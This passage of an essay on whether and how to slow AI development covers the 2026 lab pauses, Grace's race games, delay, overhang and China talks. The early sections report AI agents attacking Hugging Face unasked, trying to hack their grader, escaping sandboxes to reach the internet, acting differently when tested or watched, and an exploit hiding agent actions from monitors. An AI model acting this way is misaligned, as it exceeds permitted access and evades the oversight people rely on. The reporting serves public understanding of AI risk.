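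Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. The company would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Safety-minded people had founded, led and staffed the company, so the departure of careful people does not explain the change. It came from competitive pressure, which the founders had expected to handle better than others would. Anthropic could reply that stopping alone achieves little if a less careful company goes ahead, and that may be right. But people had pointed to the pledge as a reason to trust in changing companies from inside, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

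### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow such work. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now worked at Thinking Machines. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

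Nothing like this had happened in 2022, and insiders clearly deserve the credit for it. The document is still cautious. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do it yet. They also conceded that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist was among them, which makes it hard to still believe that ordinary employees could have talked their company into stopping by itself.

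In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

OpenAI then did slow down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in TIME on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Both accounts may be true, and in both OpenAI was responding to something a model did. Insiders still had to notice it and decide to act, and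 a company with no safety staff might have done neither. But safety staff had been there for years without a comparable pause, so the models' behavior looks like the more important cause.

According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested Astra found that around half the time it could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

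Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a worldwide arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. He did not call for a halt to training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his alternative to an open-ended pause as a set of checkpoints, under which a model that reached some level of capability could not go further until its makers had shown that it had particular safety properties.

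He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. Neither reason was pressure from his staff, but he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' statement and linked to it, and one of his co-founders had signed it. We can't tell from his essay whether the employees persuaded him or he already agreed and found their phrase useful. Even if they did persuade him, he might still have cited the attack because it is the better argument for outsiders.

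OpenAI's next pause came in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company suspended training of its most capable models and restarted it on 1 October, 11 days later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that in the meantime the company moved training into an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet before OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used.

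OpenAI paused frontier AI training after an accident and resumed it after engineering work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that OpenAI's own safeguards had missed. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

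### Autumn: evaluators and a delay without an accident

Amodei's promise about evaluators was a fair test of the Race to the Top, because Altman pledged to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi was glad that OpenAI had done this without being forced to, but thought it fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. For example, Apollo could publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently.

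So the competitor did copy the careful company, about two months later and in a weaker form. Government may also have influenced this. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the labs had signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Anthropic then delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next frontier system. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Amodei said that no actual or suspected safety incident had prompted it. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on the next model's capabilities, and moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment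 and security.

Of all these events, this delay is the best evidence for the hope of steering a lab from inside. No accident of its own forced Anthropic to wait, and months earlier it had dropped the pledge that might have required it to. The staff may well have pushed for the delay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that shortly before Thanksgiving many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. But he also had a political reason to delay, since he was asking Congress for new laws and offered Anthropic's own steps as proof that it believed in them. He had also written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The delay could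 have come from staff opinion, the political campaign or the Hugging Face attack, and the public evidence can't separate these causes.

The delay was also short, at six weeks, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Amodei had written that month that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people used the time for alignment. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

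By then some of the most powerful insiders were asking for help from outside. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Amodei suggested that government should be able to block training runs and releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". If the head of a lab needs a law to slow the field down, a worried researcher who took a job there in 2022 could not have done it alone. Work inside the labs may still have been worth doing, but it was a poor reason for everyone else not to oppose the companies.

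## The fear of losing a race, and doubts that delay would help

A company that stops while its rivals are close behind may let them overtake it. In 2022 this was a leading argument against putting any pressure on the labs. An essay in Time later described some people's worry that if researchers in the West, or at one particular lab, don't move fast, someone less responsible will, such as a lab in China that makes no effort to avoid the biggest risks.

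Alexander wrote that people in AI policy feared a "race dynamic", in which several companies or governments compete to be first to AGI. The competitors do the safety work their systems need to function, but have little time for more distant or theoretical dangers. A single team with a clear lead would be much better, because it could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident its systems were safe. In 2022 the leading companies took the community's arguments seriously, so it seemed wise to keep them ahead.

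He expected a campaign of shaming to do the opposite. If it worked, managers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would be persuaded, or their staff would grumble and quit, and companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably use whatever half-finished alignment methods researchers had by then, even if these cost time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook, thought AI would be fine and had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

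Regulation could avoid this problem by slowing every American company at once, but it would not slow China. Alexander wrote that China treated leadership in AI as a cornerstone of its national security, because AI would help its surveillance state and beating America would be a matter of pride. He therefore added a third possibility, in which China builds superintelligence in 2048.

Alexander said that he had made up these dates and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case the thirty extra years might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them. This is a large concession, because the race argument weighs extra years against a less careful builder, and its conclusion depends on the size of each. Thirty extra years would almost certainly be worth having a less careful builder, though four might not be. Alexander estimated neither quantity, so his argument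 showed only that pressure could backfire.

The argument also justifies less than people used it to justify. It is a reason to go easy on careful labs, but not on Facebook or Salesforce, and if anything it is a reason to oppose them first. Shame might not have worked on them, but a law would have. One critic of Grace thought that even laws could fall on the wrong companies. If the public demanded limits on computing power for "AGI companies", these might bind the companies with AGI safety teams and miss others that were sceptical of AGI and said they were just building powerful tools. A badly written law could well do this, but a limit that depended on the amount of computing power would cover both groups.

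### Whether it is an arms race

Grace did not accept that the builders of AI were in an arms race, and she used three small games to explain why. In each game, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up 1 unit.

In the arms race, a player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other holds back, a player who builds gains 9. If the other builds, a player who builds loses 1 and one who holds back loses 10. Both players therefore build, and each ends up 1 unit poorer than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Grace thinks the arms race amounts to playing it repeatedly.

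Grace calls her next game the suicide race. If either player builds, both lose everything they have. A builder loses 10 plus the unit spent on building, while a player who holds back loses only the 10, so holding back is better even for a player who expects the other to build. She concludes that anyone who thinks powerful AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because others are building it.

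Few people are that pessimistic, so in her middle game, building has a 50% chance of causing ruin. If it doesn't, the rules of the arms race apply. Each payoff is therefore the average of the payoffs in the other two games. The table shows the expected payoffs for one player, "you".

| | Neither builds | Only you build | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race (no chance of ruin) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
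| Even chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race (certain ruin) | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the middle game, building alone returns −1. You lose 1 by building, and the even chance of taking 10 from the other player cancels out the even chance of losing 10 to extinction. Your best choice is therefore to do what the other player does. If they hold back, you get 0 by holding back rather than −1 by building, and if they build, you get −6 by building rather than −10 by holding back.

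Grace stops at a 50% chance of ruin, but her rules can be extended to any chance p with simple arithmetic that is not in her essay. A side that builds alone gives up 1, then gains 10 with probability 1 − p or loses 10 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20p. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each expects −1 − 10p. A side that holds back while the other builds always loses 10, either to the builder or in the catastrophe.

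With Grace's numbers, building alone beats mutual restraint only if 9 − 20p is above 0, which means p, the chance of ruin, is below 45%. If the other player builds, building beats holding back only if −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p is below 90%. So a player does best to always build if p is below 45%, copy the other player if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%.

Copying the other player requires guessing what they will do. In the middle game, mutual restraint is stable if each side trusts the other. But by the same arithmetic, at a 50% chance of ruin, you should build if you think there is more than a 20% chance that the other player will. At a 60% chance of ruin, that threshold rises to 50%. Moderate suspicion is therefore enough to start a race that neither side wants. In a related argument, Grace thought it made little sense to hold back against an opponent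 you know to be mistaken and racing anyway, but that holding back while talking to the opponent was a good strategy, at least in theory.

She also warned that all these numbers were invented, and that the loss from human extinction is more than ten times the cost of building powerful AI. The results are quite sensitive to the size of that loss. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and losing to a rival still counts as 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, which is inside the 5 to 10% range that the median machine learning researcher in her survey gave for extinction. With these numbers and a 50% chance of ruin, you should build only if you are more than 92% sure that the other player will.

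The 90% threshold doesn't change, however. Once the other player builds, the chance of extinction is the same whether or not you build too, so how bad extinction would be doesn't affect your choice. Even someone who cared enormously about extinction could therefore have a reason to race against a rival who was certain to build. This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. In a real race, each side would probably cut its safety work to keep up with the other, so joining in would make extinction more likely.

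### Giving the rival your safety research

Grace describes how this kind of conversation goes with her friends. She says there is no incentive to race if winning means everyone dies. They answer that there is still some hope of surviving, that the other side will build anyway, and that the future would be a bit better if our side controlled it. She suggests working on safety, since that would help whoever wins. They reply that the rival might not use the research, and that its values are probably worse. She doubts that foreign values are much worse, as any humans with vast intelligence available to them could probably create something like a utopia. They say the rival might still be more foolish and permanently lock in a badly thought-out version of its values.

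The result was a spreadsheet with two models. In one, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. The more a player invests in capabilities relative to the other, the likelier it is to build AGI first. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The outcome depends on who wins and whether the winner's AI is aligned, with some allowance for the winner doing something foolish. In the other, players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is set outside the model.

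She used the model with divided effort for an example where she thought most people's intuition would be to race. In it, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of leading to a mediocre "lock-in", in which the winner uses AI to make a poor set of values permanent. Mediocre worlds are worth 5% as much as utopia, or minus 5% if they are bad. The rival is slightly worse than you, because 5% of its mediocre lock-ins are actively terrible, and even with aligned AGI it has a 5% chance of ending in a bad mediocre world. The rival spends nothing on safety. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of winning, but if you spend everything on safety, you have no chance. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

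In this situation, the best choice in the model is to put everything into safety. The rival then wins for certain, but with half of full safety, and Grace says this is worth a lot more than the lost chance of winning. If you had won, it would have been without much safety, which is worse than the rival winning safely.

A rough calculation, simpler than Grace's spreadsheet, illustrates this. It adds two assumptions that aren't hers: half of full safety gives an even chance of an aligned AI, and the 86% of unaligned cases she doesn't describe turn out as well as utopia. If utopia counts as 1 and extinction as 0, racing gives an expected value of about 0.86 whoever wins, while putting everything into safety gives about 0.91.

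The gain is so clear because a victory by this rival is almost as good as your own. If everything the rival achieves were worth a tenth less, racing at full speed would be slightly better than working only on safety. Grace and her friends therefore disagree mostly about how bad the rival is and whether it would use the research. Under Grace's own model, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship has a coherent reason to race. But Grace claimed only that the answer is not obvious and changes with plausible assumptions, and the calculation supports that.

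### What the builders believe

Several people who replied to Grace thought her games gave the players beliefs that real decision makers don't have. One wrote that policymakers generally find the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from fast progress, and that they are more afraid of each other than Grace's payoffs suggest. This reader said some people think a lasting dictatorship under the Chinese Communist Party is a greater risk than AI turning against humanity, and may add that AI safety has made even less headway in China than in democracies. Another reader answered that nobody really knew what policymakers and voters wanted from AI, and that their views were changing fast.

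Companies also have private reasons to take risks. One writer pointed out that a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money selling access to them while a competitor earns a 50% margin, so it must keep up to survive. Its managers would die whether their own AI or a rival's destroyed the world, so the risk of extinction does little to discourage them if they expect someone else to build such AI anyway. But they alone would receive the gains from winning.

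Grace hoped that good information might be enough to stop people from building AI. She noted that almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty was needed to prevent it, because people can see that it isn't in their interest. If AI is so dangerous that building it is a bad bet for the builder, making this widely known could have the same effect. Coordination can also come from habit, as when people who admire Victorian clothes still don't wear them in the street. Countries with similar interests could pass similar laws without a formal agreement.

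A commenter replied that AI differs from sand because small amounts of it are good. A lab is usually deciding whether to build a system 1% better than the best one available, which tends to bring prettier pictures or better predictions of how proteins fold. Nobody knows which step would kill everyone. Progress stops when most of those with the power to stop it think the next step does more harm than good. But if 99 labs think so and one disagrees, that lab can still take the step unless something prevents it.

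This seems to me the best objection to the games. A hundred steps that each carry a half-percent chance of catastrophe add up to a 39% chance, though each step is far below the 45% at which Grace's lone builder would hesitate. This is a reason to agree on limits well in advance, because a lab that judges one step at a time may never reach a convenient place to stop.

These objections are a better explanation of why labs and governments raced than of why the AI risk community kept quiet. Its members were often the ones who thought ruin likely. In Grace's game, suppose a pessimist who puts the chance of ruin at 60% faces an optimist who puts it at 5%. The optimist always builds, so the pessimist should build too, and both get the outcome the pessimist feared. But if the pessimist can persuade the optimist that the chance is above 45%, both can hold back. On this model, the community had a strong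 reason to argue loudly that AI was dangerous, including to the public, governments and people in China. The fear of a race would justify hesitating before a campaign that slowed only OpenAI, but it made persuading people elsewhere more urgent.

The fear of losing a race also left open whether to approach China. Grace pointed out that if the United States would gladly limit AI but for the fear that China would press ahead, then China was in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would accept. Somebody could have tried to explain this to people in China. She also complained that people expect an enemy to believe whatever would lead it to race, as though it would refuse to notice that the technology was deadly.

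### A year or two

Some people accepted all of this and still thought slowing AI was pointless, because it would only postpone the destruction of the world by a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI group would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected that two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five more groups could too. He argued that even if every powerful group held back together, this would only delay the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere.

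Grace thought that even a couple of years could be worth a great deal. Safety research and policy work would continue, and a year for the whole world is eight billion person-years, only a tiny part of which has to be useful. Relations between countries change often, so each year brings some chance that an impossible agreement becomes possible. Public opinion can change very quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread, so during one extra year people might be persuaded to grant several more. If doom were otherwise certain, even more time for random events would be an improvement. She also doubted that the delay would be only a year or two, because regulation and public distaste often slow things by much longer.

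Someone who expects no progress on alignment in two years, as some of the gloomier researchers did, will not find the point about research very persuasive. The points about politics do not depend on such progress, and later events support them fairly well. Within four years of her essay, more than a thousand employees of the leading labs had asked for the means to slow AI development, and Amodei had called for limits on its pace, neither of which many people would have predicted in 2022.

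But much of what persuaded people was the behavior of AI models, since both of Amodei's reasons for changing his mind were things that advanced models had done. If development had stopped at the models of 2022, people would have had more time but less evidence to alarm them. Grace acknowledged that opinion on Covid moved fast in February 2020 because evidence was pouring in. Delay therefore helps politics most if people keep learning about the danger in the meantime, from demonstrations, research on existing models or small accidents.

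Grace was dismissive of the opposite worry, that a halt might never end and humanity would fail to reach space or would die when the sun swallows the Earth. She found it so strange that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning. A permanent halt would also require complete and lasting control, which the people who call delay futile say nobody can achieve.

### Progress that waits behind a dam

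A more technical objection is that delay could make AI's arrival more dangerous. During a halt, chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and know-how that builders can use all at once when the halt ends. Matuschak argues in *Slow down AI*, a page of notes, that an overhang makes it easier for anyone who ignores the rules to train a powerful system, and that a ban that ends suddenly may bring a sudden jump in capability.

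One reader of Grace's essay thought, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would bring AGI slightly sooner, because researchers would switch from building larger models to inventing better methods. Another critic feared that cheaper computing and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over once someone built one.

Grace listed the arguments for speed without trying to settle them. Building whatever people can build as soon as they can probably makes progress smoother, which makes it harder for one group to get far ahead and lets everyone see what AI can do. If a fixed amount of slowing is available, for example because a careful country has a lead of a few years, it may be best to use it near the end, when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. And if potential progress grows at a steady rate, as spending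 on hardware might, then pushing ahead now means slower progress later, with more time to work close to the dangerous systems and learn from them.

In a LessWrong debate in 2023, one participant put rough numbers on this last argument. He thought that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the final systems forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers take time regardless of what today's models can do. Slower progress later would recover the other half-year. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the half-year recovered would make up for the year lost now.

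The same calculation applies in reverse to slowing down. A year of delay gains a year of present time and loses some fraction of a year later. Delay is worthwhile if that fraction, multiplied by the value of later time relative to present time, is less than 1. If the fraction is one half and later time is worth twice as much, the gain and loss cancel. Several people thought that safety research near the end would be worth ten times as much as early research, and on that assumption delay is worthwhile only if less than a tenth of it is lost later. The participant who proposed the calculation thought faster progress had probably helped until around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and had been harmful since, though less so than people who ignored this effect supposed.

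There was a little evidence on the crucial question of how much of a delay disappears later. A researcher at Grace's project replied that he and his colleagues had looked at records of progress in AI and other technologies. If progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, a big advance should be followed by slower progress. They found instead that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. If that is right, most of any delay or advance persists, and the overhang effect is weak. But the work was unpublished and very preliminary, with a small data set and no rigorous statistics. It also measured advances rather than delays, and a ban under which chips pile up in warehouses might have a different effect.

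A ban on large training runs that leaves chip factories and algorithm research alone will build up an overhang, while a limit on chip production will build up much less of one. Grace's list of possible measures included reducing the supply of computing power for AI and publishing fewer results, both of which would hold back the inputs to progress as well as the finished models. Ending a slowdown gradually would also avoid the jump. After the alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic had led to louder calls for a pause, one LessWrong writer similarly argued that slowing AI down made more sense than stopping it.

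### Saving the delay for later

People who wanted to slow AI later rather than in 2022 argued that extra time is more useful once researchers have advanced systems to test their ideas on, and that governments and companies are more likely to cooperate after a frightening demonstration. One commenter suggested describing the goal as laying the groundwork for a future slowdown, and thought an extra year with quite advanced AI might be worth ten ordinary years.

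The commenter also gave the counterargument that some research can't be hurried by adding people, because someone must find out that a theory is wrong before anyone can build a better one. If so, early years would be valuable even with weak models. Matuschak thought the case for waiting was probably right for methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. But much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had come from very small systems.

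Amodei claimed in 2026 that nobody could have used a pause well in 2023, which is a strong form of the case for waiting. He may be right about alignment research, but the claim applies much less to laws, inspections and treaties, which take years to set up whatever the models can do. For a government to halt a dangerous training run in 2026, someone would have had to draft the law, find the inspectors and win over other countries well before then. The idea of slowing later is therefore a poor excuse for making no plans early, as its supporters who spoke of groundwork had seen, though it is a much better excuse for not campaigning to halt AI in 2022.

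### China in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released a reading of a new essay in which Alexander returned to the race with China. He agreed that if superintelligence is possible, it is very important that the free world gets it first. But he argued that safety measures affect the race too little to matter.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, summarises Alexander's reasons. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. China was pursuing a "fast follow" strategy of copying the leaders quickly and concentrating on uses for AI. American controls on chip exports mattered far more, and could determine whether the lead was 30 times or 1.7 times. Alexander found it inconsistent to oppose safety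 rules for the sake of the race while supporting chip sales to China.

If these figures are right, one version of the 2022 argument fails. A country with ten times its rival's computing power could spend 2% of it on safety and still have 9.8 times its rival's total for everything else. People who feared losing to China therefore did not need to oppose rules that require tests or safety plans.

But they don't show that slowing AI in Grace's broader sense would be as small a burden. A rule that adds 2% to the cost of a training run is very different from a rule that forbids the run for two years. The estimate of the lead is more useful for that question, since a country can wait for a while without losing its lead only if it is well ahead. On those figures, export controls would have given the United States some room for a delay, and selling chips to China would have used it up.

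By then some people also worried that a little alarm could be worse than none. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a "valley of doom". When few people in power take AGI seriously, some modest restraint may be possible. As they see how powerful it could be, they become much more likely to race for it, and only a further rise in awareness would make them cautious. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop a race by spreading information, because a government may learn that AI will be enormously powerful well before it learns that nobody knows how to control it. In the terms of Grace's games, the government would then raise its estimate of the prize without raising its estimate of the chance of ruin.

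After President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "superintelligence", while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

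The announcements contained no limit on AI development. Days later, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump had promised never to hold the technology back. On this evidence, neither government had decided to slow down, and both were still acting as if they feared falling behind.

The talks are still relevant to what people believed in 2022, when many dropped the subject because an agreement with China sounded too hard. Four years later, the two governments had a channel for warning each other about accidents, and such contact could make each side less suspicious of the other. That matters a great deal in Grace's middle game, where a player needs to be more than 80% confident that the other will hold back before doing the same.

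## Sympathy for technology and distrust of regulation

According to the arguments about races and delay, members of the AI risk community would have liked to slow the labs but saw no good way to do it. Some writers suspected that many members did not much want to slow them, because they liked technology and expected a great deal from AI, and some of them disliked regulation on principle. Anyone who hoped that somebody would eventually build AGI also had a motive to believe that stopping it was impossible.

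### Wanting the same future

AI Impacts took this idea furthest in its reply to Alexander. It compared safety researchers with environmentalists who want cleaner fossil fuels, and it broke the outlook that safety researchers share with the labs into four questions: whether humanity should have long-term goals, whether those goals should be utopian, whether the obstacles are mostly technological or mostly social, and whether AGI is the best way to reach the goals. AI Impacts thought that safety and capabilities researchers tend to give the same answers.

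The writer's own answers were yes, yes with caution, a mixture, and no. Someone with these answers shares most of the labs' hopes but does not want to see AGI, so the last question matters most for slowing AI. The writer also thought that safety researchers' futurism was, if anything, more extreme than that of capabilities researchers, because safety researchers may be even surer that AI is the most important thing about the future.

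According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky started his career trying to build AGI, captivated by the progress that a superhuman mind could bring. He turned to safety when he realised that such a system could be very hard to control, and possibly deadly. In 2022 his colleague Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger published the post "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". So even some of the most pessimistic people in the community thought that humanity would need the technology eventually.

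But Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted AGI eventually, still went on to write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. This is consistent, because a person who expects AGI to bring utopia has more to lose from extinction than a person who doesn't. If the good future would last a million years, arriving ten years late loses a thousandth of one per cent of it, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would justify the delay. The shared outlook explains quite well why safety researchers felt at home in the labs, but it explains why they didn't want to slow the labs only if they were also impatient for AGI.

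There is also little evidence for the diagnosis. AI Impacts gives no figures on how safety researchers answer its four questions, and because Grace runs the project, its reply is not an independent check on her impressions.

### Living to see it

Grace suggested that the impatience might come from the hope that advanced AI will bring very long and happy lives. Getting there a little later is fine for posterity, but people alive today could die just before it happens, which she called "pretty disappointing". Someone who really believes in this future may be tempted to try for safe AI in time to save their own generation, even if that is unlikely to work, rather than take a slower path on which they will certainly die.

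This motive can be defended with a respectable argument. Some philosophers hold "person-affecting" views, according to which what matters is how an action affects particular people. In some versions, people who may never exist count for little or nothing. One LessWrong commenter who gives such views substantial weight argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another conceded that building AGI was probably the best choice for somebody who ignored future people. This commenter reasoned that if a careful path took more than fifty years, most people now alive would die of old age first, so rushing would be better as long as it had less than a 50% chance of causing extinction.

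A rough calculation shows how much delay this argument allows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Suppose, very generously to the case against delay, that a safe AGI would immediately end nearly all of these deaths. Then a year's delay is worthwhile for the present population if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to lower it by about four points, for example from Ord's 10% to 6%. A few years of delay could meet this demanding standard if people used them well. A fifty-year delay could not, because it would have to lower the risk by nearly forty points and Ord's estimate is only 10%. Giving even modest weight to future generations makes the case for delay far stronger.

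Whether delaying AI improves a person's own chance of survival depends on their age. A thirty-year-old in a rich country has one or two chances in a thousand of dying within the year, while an eighty-five-year-old has about one in ten. If a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, it improves the younger person's prospects and worsens the older person's. Many people in the community were in their twenties and thirties, so self-interest, judged accurately, should have made them fairly patient. The hope of a longer life may still have influenced them, since people seldom do this calculation and some had parents to think of. But it does not explain well why young people would refuse a delay of two or three years.

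Grace also doubted that slowing AI means giving up these hopes. She thought that applying existing techniques further, without scaling them up, could plausibly help a lot with ageing and other medical problems, and that shifting effort from general agents to narrow medical systems might bring more progress. She acknowledged that others disagreed. Neither she nor AI Impacts, which also wanted people to work on such problems directly, estimated how much this approach would achieve. Better tools for finding drugs would not much reassure someone who expects a cure for ageing only from a superintelligence.

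### Luddites and interesting work

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and people now use their name as an insult. Grace thought that people who deeply appreciate what technology has done for humanity found it painful to side with the Luddites, even superficially.

She answered that some technologies are better than others, and that people who love technology should want the good ones. In her view, somebody who leaves AGI out of their utopia because they think it will probably destroy the world is about as much a Luddite as somebody who leaves out radioactive toothpaste. In a footnote she guessed that the original Luddites also saw the changes they faced as the opposite of progress, and asked whether they had been wrong to want to avoid those changes.

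In 2026 she made a similar point about the word "progress", which normally means that things are getting better. She argued that people who say nobody can prevent progress use the word for any increase in knowledge and tools, and so assume what they should be arguing for. If people build machines that destroy humanity, they will have prevented progress in the ordinary sense.

This is a good answer for people who think AGI is very likely to kill everyone. But many members of the community put the probability at only 5 or 10%, and expected wonderful things otherwise. Opposing radioactive toothpaste is easy because nobody wants it. A person who sees a 90% chance of a cure for cancer and a 10% chance of disaster would have reason to regret a delay. Their discomfort about asking for one is reasonable, though it hardly justifies accepting a one in ten chance of extinction.

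Another attraction Grace listed is that understanding minds well enough to make new ones out of mathematics is an incredibly deep and interesting project, and it feels right to take part in it. She did not argue against this attraction, and she illustrated it by citing a co-founder of modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. Even warnings about AI could make it more attractive. The review of Yudkowsky's book describes his warnings about the power of AI as "intoxicating".

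The appeal of the work explains why someone would take a job at a lab better than it explains why someone outside the labs didn't lobby against them. It may have influenced outsiders less directly. Alignment research, unlike lobbying a legislature, is full of hard puzzles about minds, so people who came to the subject because it fascinated them would naturally prefer research, even if they had nothing against lobbying.

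### How libertarian the community was

The essays give little support to the plausible idea that the community was too libertarian to ask for regulation. Grace never mentions libertarianism in hers, and Alexander mentions it only to describe his own reaction. On Astral Codex Ten he imagined rules that would let only three big companies research AGI and make them do it slowly and carefully. He hated this as a "sort-of-libertarian", but as a sort-of-utilitarian he would go along with it if necessary. He had the same reaction to rules on data ownership that might deprive AI of training material.

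He was also not hostile to all government action. He noted that official bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, sometimes help an industry, as they had with cryptography standards, and he thought safety standards might even speed up the release of AI products that were actually safe.

Surveys do not suggest that the movement was libertarian either. In effective altruists' own surveys, a large majority have placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a small minority have called themselves libertarians. LessWrong's surveys in the 2010s found a larger libertarian minority, but liberals and social democrats together outnumbered it. These labels are a rough guide at best to views on regulation, because someone on the left can think drug regulators are far too cautious, and a libertarian can support regulation to prevent the end of the world. A proper test of the idea would compare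 what libertarians and other members thought about slowing AI.

In 2023 one blogger proposed a version of this diagnosis that applied mostly to people outside the community. The economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both very enthusiastic about technology, had published arguments against worrying about AI that the blogger found bizarrely poor. His theory was that they thought public debate could not handle nuance. On this view, society has a single dial that sets how restrictive it is about everything from housing and energy to AI. Any talk of extinction turns the dial toward restriction, so people who want growth should cheer for progress and not worry much about whether each argument is correct. He compared this with Covid, when people argued mostly about whether to have more or fewer restrictions, and much less about which ones worked.

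The blogger himself thought AI might well kill everyone. Even so, he said that if there really were one dial, he would turn it up almost all the way, because a richer and less desperate society would make better decisions, including about AI. He proposed that people who feared AI campaign for building and growth in other fields and press for safety mainly in private, with labs and officials. In return, the enthusiasts could support those private efforts, or at least politely decline to discuss extinction.

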